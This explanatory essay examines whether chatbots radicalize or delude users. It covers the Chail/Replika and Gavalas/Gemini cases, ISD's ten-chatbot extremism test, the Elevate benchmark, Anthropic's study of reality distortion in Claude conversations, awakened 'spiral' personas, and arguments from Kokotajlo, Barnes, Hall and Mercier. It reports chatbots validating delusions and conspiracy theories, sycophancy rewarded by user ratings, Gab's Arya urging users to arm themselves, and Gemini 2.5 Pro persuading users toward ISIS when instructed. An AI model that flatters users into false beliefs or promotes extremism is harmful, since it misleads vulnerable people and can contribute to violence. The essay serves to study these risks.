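In all the human experiments, paid volunteers talked to a chatbot for a few minutes and then reported what they thought. Outside a study, a believer can end the conversation at any time, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Payment may not be the only reason participants keep talking, though. In the 2025 political study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

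Chatbot conversations appear to have much larger effects than feeds. X's ranked feed moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, while the 2024 conversations moved conspiracy belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in eight minutes. Part of this gap exists because the researchers excluded everyone who rated their theory below 50. The remaining ratings varied less than usual, and this smaller standard deviation made the changes look larger. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 25 points, the same changes would be about 0.5 and 0.7, still several times the effect of the feed.

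The comparison also favors the chatbot because it was instructed to argue for one side, while the control group heard nothing about the subject. The feed experiment compared two ways of choosing posts, both of which included plenty of politics from both sides. A feed filled with arguments for a single view would be a fairer comparison. People also return to their feeds every day, while most of the effect of one political conversation had disappeared within ten months. We can't tell from these experiments whether the effects of daily conversations would add up or soon stop growing.

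These experiments are not yet evidence that chatbots change people's values. The conspiracy studies measured how likely participants thought a statement was to be true. Support for a policy is closer to a value, but people can change their minds about a policy because they have learned something, and the models were most persuasive when they supplied information. In the election study, arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information.

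A chatbot could raise a woman's support for cutting foreign aid by 13 points either by convincing her that officials waste the money or by making her care less about people abroad. Her score would be the same in both cases. Only the second change should also make her less willing, a year later, to give to a famine appeal that she knows is well run.

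## Chatbots in conversations about extremism and delusion, 2021 to 2026

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for, but outside the laboratory the user usually already holds the belief and the chatbot responds to it. In one of the earliest cases to reach a court, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was 19, was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika. Companion chatbots are designed for users to bond with emotionally, and Chail thought of Sarai as someone he loved.

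### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

The judge set out the evidence in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). Chail joined Replika 23 days after he bought the crossbow and 23 days before police arrested him. He told a psychiatrist he had formed the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge British troops' massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919. That spring he also began to believe he was a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*. In his journal he dated the plan to his school days, but he also wrote there that he would remove the parts where he was lying. He later said his early accounts had exaggerated how long he spent planning.

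Sarai's replies were inconsistent. When Chail said he was an assassin, the chatbot answered "I'm impressed", according to Gizmodo. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. It also told him that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. Three days before the arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it assured him it would be all right. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that death would unite them.

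Psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind. Christian Brown, who treated him, thought he had a first episode of psychosis around the time of the offenses and that, being lonely and suicidal, he would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to give. BBC News (2023) reported that Nigel Blackwood, a prosecution witness, saw no "fundamental breach with reality". According to Telangana Today, the judge found that Chail had conceived the act "when he was not psychotic" and became psychotic later.

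If the judge was right, Replika gave Chail neither the goal nor the belief that revenge justified it. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes a fantasy that grew, through sustained conversation with the chatbot, into a belief that the planned killing was moral, but the dates don't fit that account very well.

The chatbot may still have affected whether and when he acted. Chail told Brown that the hope of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive. But he told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered hearing that his purpose was to live. If both statements are true, the chatbot contributed both to his going to Windsor and to his surrender. His second statement is harder to believe, because he had twice told the officer who approached him that he was there to kill the Queen.

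Even a complete chat log could not show how much the chatbot, Sarai, influenced Chail. He had heard voices since childhood and told doctors that the app and a female voice he used to hear were the same person. He continued to experience Sarai's presence in a secure hospital until he took antipsychotic medication. Some of what he remembered Sarai saying may therefore never have appeared in the app.

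### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the complaint concerns the last seven weeks of his son's life. Most of what is publicly known about the case is the family's side.

The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, convinced Gavalas that it was a fully sentient superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had a mission to lead a war to free it. It also alleges that Gemini persuaded him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*. When he wrote that he was afraid of dying, Gemini replied that he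 was choosing "to arrive", according to the complaint as quoted by CBS News. Google responded that Gemini had told him repeatedly that it was an AI and had directed him to crisis hotlines, The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since over weeks of conversation Gemini could have sent many warnings and also many messages that undermined them.

The Decoder also reports that Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems. This would make his case stronger evidence of influence than Chail's, because Chail had a plan and a weapon before he started talking to Sarai, and Gavalas apparently had neither. But the lack of a documented history doesn't rule out illness, since a first psychosis has no earlier record. Outsiders would need the whole log to see whether each part of the story first appeared in Gavalas's messages or Gemini's, and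 even the log would not show what he already suspected when he opened the app.

The alleged change was mainly in his factual beliefs, not his values. His delusion also differed from extremism because he belonged to no movement and shared no doctrine with other people.

### How a conversation becomes a closed loop

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with emotionally attached users, describes how these conversations develop. The user treats the chatbot as a person in some small way, the chatbot accepts this, and the user goes slightly further in the next message, after which the pattern repeats.

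A suspicion could grow in the same way. Suppose a man writes that his coworkers stop talking when he walks in, and the chatbot replies that this must hurt and that he should trust his instincts. He then asks why they might be watching him, and it suggests some reasons. After an hour he has a detailed theory that nobody else who knows the coworkers has heard.

This requires a chatbot that tends to agree and a conversation that nobody else joins. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT responded affirmatively to users ten times as often as it responded critically. Most of this agreement is probably harmless, because much of what people tell chatbots is true or a matter of taste. But OpenAI withdrew one version of its GPT-4o model over concerns that its agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs.

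A conversation with a chatbot is private from the first message, whereas Faisal had to talk Alex out of visiting the mosque near her house. Other people don't always correct false beliefs, though, as QAnon's research groups showed. Chatbots that argue with people can lower their confidence in conspiracy theories, so whether a chatbot reinforces such beliefs depends on how the company trained its model.

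Researchers have tested parts of this process with simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), chatbots' replies to simulated vulnerable users became more concerning, on average, as conversations went on. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others got worse and then recovered. Outcomes depended on the simulated user's vulnerability and intentions as well as on the chatbot.

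Such tests show only the chatbot's side of the feedback loop. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another language model, Kimi K2, plays the user by following written instructions, and will keep escalating if instructed to.

### Ten systems and 1,800 replies

The most detailed test on extremism is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, published in July 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Dukić and colleagues tested six mainstream general-purpose chatbots, three companion chatbots and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network where QAnon communities had gathered.

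The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each theme, the analysts played a user in three phases: someone curious or aggrieved, someone who already held extremist views, and someone who wanted to act on them. Two analysts separately ran every combination of theme and phase. Each began with the same two scripted messages, then improvised from a list of follow-ups, up to a total of ten messages. This produced 18 conversations and 180 replies for each system.

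The analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical). A reply that partly validated a harmful idea got a 3, and one that clearly reinforced it got a 4. Dukić and colleagues call scores of 4 and 5 "higher-risk".

| System | Average score | Higher-risk replies, of 180 | Change from first to tenth reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |
| Nomi* | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
| Replika* | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
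| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Llama via Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Character.ai* | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

*Companion chatbots.

Arya, Gab's chatbot, did far worse than the others. Nine in ten of its replies were higher-risk, and it often introduced conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned. Its risk score was highest with users who were merely curious. People who choose a chatbot from Gab are probably already drawn to such views, but Arya was also in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026, where other people could come across it.

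The nine mainstream systems produced 54 higher-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi and Gemini accounted for two thirds of these. Companion chatbots gave a higher-risk reply about once in 16 and general-purpose ones about once in 51. However, Character.ai scored lower on average than Gemini or Llama, so the difference in average scores between the two types comes from two companion products. The researchers had set up the companions' characters to be "judgement-free", "edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth", which may have made them more likely to go along with extremist talk.

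The average score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. Nomi and Replika account for about half of that rise. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes a conversation about feminism in which Nomi gradually gave ground and ended with "I will no longer defend feminism". Dukić and colleagues suggest that a model's early caution gets diluted as the conversation grows, or that its training rewards agreement. Their method could also have contributed, because analysts had instructions to press harder wherever a chatbot showed weakness, which made later messages better targeted than earlier ones.

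Scores hardly changed between the phases, averaging 1.8 for curious users, 1.6 for convinced ones and 1.7 for those who wanted to act, although chatbots should be most careful with the last group. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations down. It detected where a series of messages was heading and suggested that the user talk to someone they trusted.

Higher-risk replies mostly concerned beliefs. When Arya's replies are included, 56% of the higher-risk replies validated or introduced a conspiracy theory. Dukić and colleagues write that no system encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued strongly against it. That description is generous to Arya, which told a user to "Arm your household now" in another exchange quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion. The researchers also coded 26 of Arya's replies as encouraging paramilitary preparation.

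The chatbots gave uncritical validation more often than they escalated. The study uses this term for replies that accept what the user has said without endorsing anything further. Such replies made up nearly half of Nomi's and about a quarter of Gemini's. After a mainstream system gave one, its next reply had a 39% chance of being the same kind.

### Why one in 30 is not a conversion rate

ISD's rate of one higher-risk reply in 30 can't be applied to chatbot use in general, because hardly anyone writes to a chatbot the way its analysts did. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million replies a day, and one message in 100,000 resembles the analysts' messages. There would be 1,000 such messages a day and about 33 higher-risk replies to them. Applying the rate to all 100 million replies would produce a figure of 3.3 million. Many of the people who received the 33 replies would have raised the conspiracy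 theory themselves.

The study does not show how many of those 33 people would come to believe anything new, because its only users were analysts, whose opinions presumably did not change. A reply scored 2 might have more effect on a lonely teenager who comes back every night than a reply scored 4 has on a convinced antisemite, whose views might not change at all. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that data linking conversations about extremism to real-world action are limited.

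The zeros in the table don't prove safety either. Even if 180 independent replies included no higher-risk ones, the true rate could be as high as about one in 60. Replies within a conversation are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Ten messages also can't show what happens over weeks, and Gavalas is said to have talked to Gemini for about two months.

### Where harm begins

The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The foundation ran a benchmark called Elevate on 11 chatbots. In November 2026, its adviser Mackenzie Rice discussed the benchmark with Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* Elevate examines how chatbots respond while a person's motivation is still forming, whereas most earlier work examined whether chatbots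 give attackers practical help.

In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe how a team tests chatbots. The team writes opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and experts check whether they are realistic. The chatbot then talks with a simulated user, and judges score the whole conversation. The experts include practitioners who work with people leaving violent movements, and the team uses their judgments as the standard for checking scores from AI judges.

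In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot should recognize when to refuse or answer only in part. In others the user is venting a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. The second kind is harder to judge. For example, if an angry man says his landlord treated him unfairly and blames the landlord's religion, a chatbot that tells him the treatment was unfair may be right, but it may also be the first to agree with him.

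Workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups produced three criteria that drew the most agreement. The basic one is that a chatbot should avoid ideological escalation, whether by endorsing the user's ideas or by introducing new ones. The people consulted and the human judges still disagreed about where harm begins. Rice told Jankowicz that a chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it. The team chose not to require unanimity, Rice said, because such disagreement is unavoidable this early in radicalization.

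Majority voting gives a clear result but discards information. With five judges, a conversation that fails by three votes to two counts the same as one that fails by five to none, so a chatbot that fails ten conversations narrowly gets the same score as one that fails ten unanimously. Reporting the votes for each conversation would show the difference and help answer people who think the benchmark penalizes chatbots for listening to someone complain.

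### What happens in ordinary use

A study by Sharma and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2026, covered about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. The models rated whether each one could distort the user's picture of reality, lead the user to value judgments that were not really their own, or lead the user to act against their own values.

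About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 2,100 had severe potential to distort their value judgments. In typical examples of the first kind, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them or that they had some grand identity. In the second kind, Claude might judge whether the user's partner was a bad person, and the user would accept the verdict. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

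Unlike ISD's one in 30, these rates come from what people actually write, so multiplying them makes some sense. A million similar conversations would include roughly 770 of the first kind and 480 of the second. But these are counts of conversations, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. The rates also measure only potential effects, because the raters saw what Claude wrote and how the user replied, but nobody asked the users later what they believed or valued.

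Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, which supports the worry that training on such ratings rewards sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found that this potential had become more common over time, though this could reflect a change in who uses Claude and what they discuss with it. Other companies' chatbots may have higher rates, since Claude scored lowest in ISD's test, but that test used different subjects and much more provocative messages.

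The press calls the severe cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Dukić and colleagues describe them as relatively rare and say they often develop gradually from conversations that seem harmless. Clinicians have difficulty telling whether the psychosis or the heavy chatbot use came first. A person in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Many people have a first episode of psychosis every year, and more and more of them will have been using a chatbot at the time. It would help to compare the dates in their chat logs with when relatives first noticed symptoms, and to compare these patients with others who seldom used chatbots.

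### Spirals and awakened personas

In 2025 some users began to share their chatbot conversations as a kind of scripture, posting on Reddit and elsewhere about personas that claimed to have awakened. Many of these personas used similar mystical language about spirals, recursion and resonance, even though they came from different people's conversations. Adele Lopez collected examples that year and published them on the forum LessWrong. She found many that seemed to have begun in the spring with GPT-4o. Some users posted manifestos that their chatbot had written, and others posted "seeds", texts that a reader could paste into another chatbot to bring out a similar persona.

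These groups look like a leaderless movement. As in QAnon, followers select the doctrine and pass it on, but here the model can write as much of it as anyone wants. A new follower needs no recruiter and can ask about the doctrine at any hour, getting answers from a persona that appears to know them.

The shared vocabulary has simpler explanations than organization. People who use the same model and ask it similar questions about consciousness will get similar answers. They also read and imitate one another's posts. The model need not aim to spread itself, since people copy text that moves them more often than text they find dull.

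Evidence about these groups is very thin. Most of it is public posts that observers searched for, so it leaves out users who tried a persona for an evening and lost interest. Some posters were probably role-playing, as on 4chan, and one person can run several accounts. Nobody has a reliable count of believers or has followed them over time. Much of the doctrine concerns the inner lives and rights of AI systems, and a person can hold such views without being deluded or extreme.

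Researchers could survey members about what they believed before they encountered the persona, which would separate people who were already interested in mysticism from people the chatbot persuaded. They could also ask what members do when a company changes the model. QAnon survived after Q stopped posting because followers could keep interpreting the old drops. A user whose persona stops answering in the familiar voice might paste the seed into another model or stop using the persona.

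## The argument from online movements to AI influence, 2020 to 2026

Years before people began to share manifestos written by their chatbots, a few writers on AI risk argued that persuasive software could strengthen whole ideologies. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) compared ideologies to species competing for territory, with people's minds as the territory. An ideology with better tools for writing, targeting and ranking its material would spread faster and lose fewer followers. Kokotajlo expected the largest and richest movements to get the best tools. There might then be fewer, more dogmatic ideologies, and people might find it harder to agree on how to handle dangers such as AI.

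Russell's argument about recommenders applies only if the software gains something by changing people. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't need that condition, because believers themselves use the tools, both on outsiders and on themselves. A man might choose an assistant because its answers reflect his faith, which is self-selection. But if he would otherwise have drifted away from that faith, the assistant has affected him even though his opinion never changed.

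The effects of small improvements could compound. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people gains as many followers each year as it loses. If better tools make it grow by 10% a year instead, it will have about 26,000 followers after ten years and 67,000 after twenty. But its rivals can buy the same tools, and the public may learn to recognize their use. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and improving defenses, and did not think the world was "likely to be driven insane by AI-powered memetic warfare". He gave a 5% chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment.

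His historical evidence was thin. He mentioned suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements, and he had the impression that public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade. Poll results on QAnon and the "deep state" hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, which gives that impression little support, though the polls cover a short period.

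Beth Barnes, another writer on AI risk, made a related argument in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes thought people had probably exaggerated the effects of social media, and that a short talk with an untrusted stranger should seldom change anything important. Friends and partners have much more influence, and AI could let someone supply a companion to everyone they want to persuade, which nobody can do with human friends. Barnes imagined an AI companion that, after some months, would affect a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, with somebody else choosing which opinions it promoted.

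Barnes feared that parents and movements would then pass on their beliefs with fewer errors and defections, and would keep their members away from everyone else's AI. Developers might cause some of this by accident, since it is easier to train a model to convince people than to be right. Anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, but judging whether it was correct may take an expert. Barnes guessed that the whole problem was about a tenth as large as the problem of AI systems that seek power, which is the standard worry.

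### Chatbots built to radicalize

Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws until November 2026, was concerned more narrowly with terrorism. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, considered seven ways generative AI might contribute to it and called radicalization by chatbots the most difficult. He described a "closed loop" in which a lonely person talks to a chatbot that glorifies terrorism, and nobody else sees the conversation. He also thought many chatbots together could simulate a supportive group.

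British law barely covers the closed loop. The offenses that cover propaganda depend on a person publishing something to other people or inviting their support. A chatbot isn't a person, its user has published nothing, and its developer cannot know exactly what the chatbot will write. Hall concluded that someone could design a chatbot to radicalize lonely people without committing a terrorism offense, provided the chatbot did not help them prepare attacks.

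Hall knew of no chatbot built for this purpose, and he set out the case against a new law. Terrorists exploit many kinds of technology, including vans. The man who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park in 2017 was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, and the BBC was not liable for what he did. A broad offense could also catch satirists or deter developers. If Parliament did want a new offense, Hall preferred one for making or supplying software specifically designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, the Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025), agreed to include his recommendation in the government's work on AI legislation.

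Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, examined Hall's evidence and concluded that terrorist chatbots "remain more a spectre than a reality". That evidence included a Character.ai persona that posed as an Islamic State commander and tried to recruit Hall. Allen also tried some personas. One, modeled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a good place to start. Another, whose name played on the Christchurch attacker's, said it was a thermal camera from the future. There was no sign that committed extremists had created either of these two.

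Allen's main practical objection is that users have to find such a chatbot themselves, so it will mostly reach people who are already curious. However, an extremist may not need to build one. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS when told to persuade a user.

### Radicalization with nobody directing it

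*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, argues that ordinary commercial chatbots might radicalize people without anyone intending it. In Varga's account, a chatbot's agreement, users' attachment to it and the privacy of the conversations can gradually lead users toward extremist beliefs that they come to regard as entirely their own.

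That last step resembles Berkowitz's explanation of QAnon, and nobody has tested it directly here either. If Varga is right about it, people influenced this way will be harder to help afterward. Programs that help people leave extremist movements often teach them to distrust the preacher or group that influenced them, and these people would not remember one.

Varga discusses attacks from 2025 and 2026 in which the attacker had used a chatbot, but acknowledges that in several the chatbot mainly supplied information. His clearest candidate for a deeper influence is the shooter who killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT kept track of the shooter's grievances for months and responded like a close friend. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. According to the complaints, staff wanted to contact the Canadian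 police, but the company's leaders closed the account instead, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has said it would now refer such an account to the police.

The base-rate problem applies to these cases too, and Varga says the evidence does not prove a single causal pathway. He has developed a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalization, so he has a commercial interest in the gap he describes.

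The gap seems real. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation also says that private conversations with AI have fewer checks than other platforms. But in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company could see the conversation, even though the police could not.

### Simulated peers

A single chatbot can tell a user that many people agree with him, but a swarm of AI agents could pose as those people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their own identities and memories, work toward shared goals, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.

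When twenty accounts on a forum report seeing the same thing, a reader may think there are twenty witnesses, even if one operator controls them all and there is at most one. Older networks of fake accounts also posed as independent people, but they were often recognizable because they posted identical messages at the same time. An AI swarm could give each account its own history, vocabulary and minor disagreements.

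Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and do not report an experiment in which a swarm changed anyone's mind. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, does not count simple botnets or groups of personas that human operators still largely direct as swarms. A company that finds a thousand fake accounts with AI-written posts has not necessarily found a swarm.

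The best-known earlier operation, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, seems to have had little effect. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of what the agency posted, and the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as an example of the limits of human operators, which AI could remove, and note that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust. But the result could equally mean that strangers on the internet rarely persuade anyone, in which case a larger and cheaper operation would fail too.

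### Why people may be hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends this second interpretation of mass persuasion in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if listening to other people had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, so people must have ways of telling useful messages from harmful ones. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons given for it. Mercier thinks these checks more often make people too stubborn than too gullible.

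On this view, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. Nazi propaganda against Jews, for example, was most effective in places with a history of antisemitism. Mercier also thinks that many false beliefs have little effect on behavior. One believer in Pizzagate took a gun to the restaurant to free the children he thought were imprisoned there, but others only left it bad reviews, which is an odd response if they really believed the same thing.

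In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, joined Mercier in applying similar reasoning to AI, arguing that fears about generative AI were overblown. Misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and AI makes it easier. But most people see little of it, while a small minority who want it see a lot. Producing more will not make everyone else want it, just as printing more astrology magazines would not create many new astrologers. They also doubted that better or more personalized falsehoods would make much difference, since propagandists could already make convincing ones and still had to get people's attention.

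Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and argued that many warnings about AI and the 2024 elections had exaggerated its effects. Schroeder and colleagues replied that AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical, and mentioned the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Both can be right, since campaigns may use AI heavily without changing many votes.

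Although they disagree, Barnes and Mercier both doubt that strangers can easily talk people into important changes. Barnes's argument depends on whether people can come to see an AI as more than a stranger. An AI companion that has given someone good advice for a year would pass Mercier's test of competence, and might seem to pass his test of goodwill. People's judgment about whom to trust developed among speakers who lived nearby and had a reputation to lose, so it may be a poor guide to software that is helpful on every subject except one.

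### What the newer experiments change

The chatbot experiments bear on some of these premises more than others.

Short conversations with chatbots changed political opinions and belief in conspiracy theories more than one would expect if people simply resisted strangers. But Mercier never claimed that good reasons fail to persuade, and the debunking conversations lost most of their effect without evidence. Mercier would have more trouble explaining why models that made many false claims also persuaded people, or why participants could hardly tell which conversation partners had made things up. People seem to weigh evidence fairly sensibly once they accept it as evidence, but they are bad at checking unfamiliar facts in the middle of a conversation.

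Other results favor the skeptics. Most of the AI's effect on political opinions disappeared within ten months, and giving models information about the participant added little to that effect. Neither result rules out Barnes's companion, which would keep talking to the person and know far more about them.

The experiments barely test the argument about demand, because researchers paid people to take part. That argument is strongest for fake news sites and openly extremist chatbots, which people have to seek out. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant. A woman who uses one to plan meals has shown no interest in a doctrine, but she could still encounter a doctrine if she later asked the assistant about the news. She wants help, and the company or the model determines what else she gets with it.

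### Four kinds of influence compared

The earlier cases differ from chatbots in several ways that affect the comparison.

| | Islamic State recruiters | QAnon | Recommender systems | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Either side; Alex wrote first | Often a promoter, a friend or the person's own search | Software suggests, user chooses | Usually the user, often about something else |
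| Human peers | Yes, online and often in person | Yes, mostly online | Only through comments and groups | None, unless users form groups |
| Attention per person | Hours a day for a few people | Shared among a group | None beyond choosing items | As much as the user wants |
| Adaptation to the individual | High | Low; followers pick the parts they like | Choice of items, based on past behavior | High; every reply can differ |
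| Control of the message | The group and each recruiter | Q, site owners, influencers and followers | Creators make it, the company ranks it | The company, and partly the user |
| What outsiders can see | Public posts, but not private chats | Most of it | The items, but not each person's feed | Very little, though the company may have records |
| How to stop it | Suspend accounts before private contact begins | Remove groups, though beliefs may remain | Change the ranking | Retrain the model, change its instructions or close accounts |

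The last row assumes that a company runs the chatbot. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Chatbots resemble recruiters in the attention they give each person and recommenders in the number of people they can reach. They have least in common with QAnon, whose followers argued in public and wrote much of the doctrine themselves. Because each resemblance is only partial, researchers can't extrapolate from a few well-documented conversions by recruiters to all chatbot users, or assume that the weak average effects of recommenders also apply to software that converses with its users.

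### Attention without company

Unlike the people who befriended Alex, a chatbot can spend hours a day with many users at once. Chail exchanged about 5,000 messages with Sarai, according to Varga, which is more than 200 a day over the 23 days before his arrest, a pace few human recruiters would have kept up.

But Alex may have stayed for the company rather than the attention. When her friends blocked her, she begged to be let back in. In ISIS she had found people who could admire her, reject her, and perhaps find her a husband. The British offenders who had radicalized mainly online also had the lowest ratings for commitment. If human company is much of what keeps people committed, chatbots may be better at starting conversions than at sustaining them.

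Quarrels between members can also drive people out of a group, whereas a chatbot need never quarrel with its user or get bored. A chatbot could also direct someone to a human group, as the Evola persona did, and the members could then continue to influence them.

If a chatbot develops a separate theory with each user, it is harder to build a movement, because those users will have little to discuss when they meet. Gavalas's alleged mission to free Gemini was about him, and nobody else could have joined it without changing the story. The groups around awakened personas overcame this problem by sharing seeds and manifestos, so that separate conversations produced similar doctrines. A swarm or a company with an agenda could do the same deliberately.

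Researchers could test how much it matters to have other people who share a belief by following people who take up an unusual belief in conversation with a chatbot, and comparing those who later find a human group that shares it with those who don't. If far more of the people who found a group still hold the belief a year later, that would suggest that the group matters, although more committed people may also be more likely to look for one.

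### One provider, millions of conversations

A chatbot company can change millions of conversations with one new instruction or one new version of a model. Nobody could have corrected QAnon in a single step, because many followers ignored even Q when they disagreed. Islamic State's recruiters improvised, and losing one of them did not change what the others said.

That power could help contain a doctrine. A single instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A company that noticed its model encouraging delusions could fix the problem for all its users at once.

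The same power could spread a doctrine. Unlike Gab's openly partisan chatbot, a popular assistant with a hidden slant would reach people who had not sought out that slant. Barnes imagined governments requiring assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and trustworthy sources. Such a requirement might begin as a sensible measure against falsehoods and later serve whoever was in power. An honest mistake would also be hard to contain, because users who compared answers would find that they matched and might take that as confirmation.

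Competition between AI companies reduces the danger, as long as their models do not share the same slant. Being able to test assistants easily also reduces it. A journalist can ask an assistant a thousand questions and publish the answers, but could never have listened to a thousand recruiters. Crude propaganda would probably not last long under such testing in a country with a free press. A slant of a few percent, or one that appears only after months of conversation, would be much harder to find.

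### A shift that everyone shares

Every attempt so far to measure influence has compared people who were exposed with people who were exposed less or not at all. If an assistant that nearly everybody uses caused a slow change, there might be no such group to compare against.

Suppose an assistant moves its users' views on some question by six points over five years. Non-users live with these people, read articles the assistant helped to write and hear politicians respond to the shift in opinion, so they move by four points. A study that compares the two groups will find an effect of two points, a third of the true effect. If the non-users also move by six, the study will find no effect. The experiments that removed Facebook's ranked feed may have had a similar problem, because their participants had already used it for years.

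Opinion polls taken over time would show the six-point change, but they would also show the effects of wars, recessions and new generations of voters. Attitudes changed a great deal in the twentieth century without chatbots, so a change in the polls would not by itself show that chatbots caused it.

This is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence of a shift. Even if a shift would leave users and non-users looking the same, finding no difference between them doesn't support the theory, because skeptics also expect no difference. People who suspect a shift need other evidence, such as a consistent slant in what assistants tell their users.

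For a while, researchers will still be able to compare countries that adopt assistants at different speeds, and rival models that may lean in different directions. They can also keep old models and ask each new version the same questions, which would show whether the answers are drifting, but not whether people's views are changing with them. A company could also give randomly chosen new users different versions for a year, with their consent, and survey them before and after. That would miss whatever users pick up from one another, so it would be better to vary the version by town, starting before most people there use the assistant every day.
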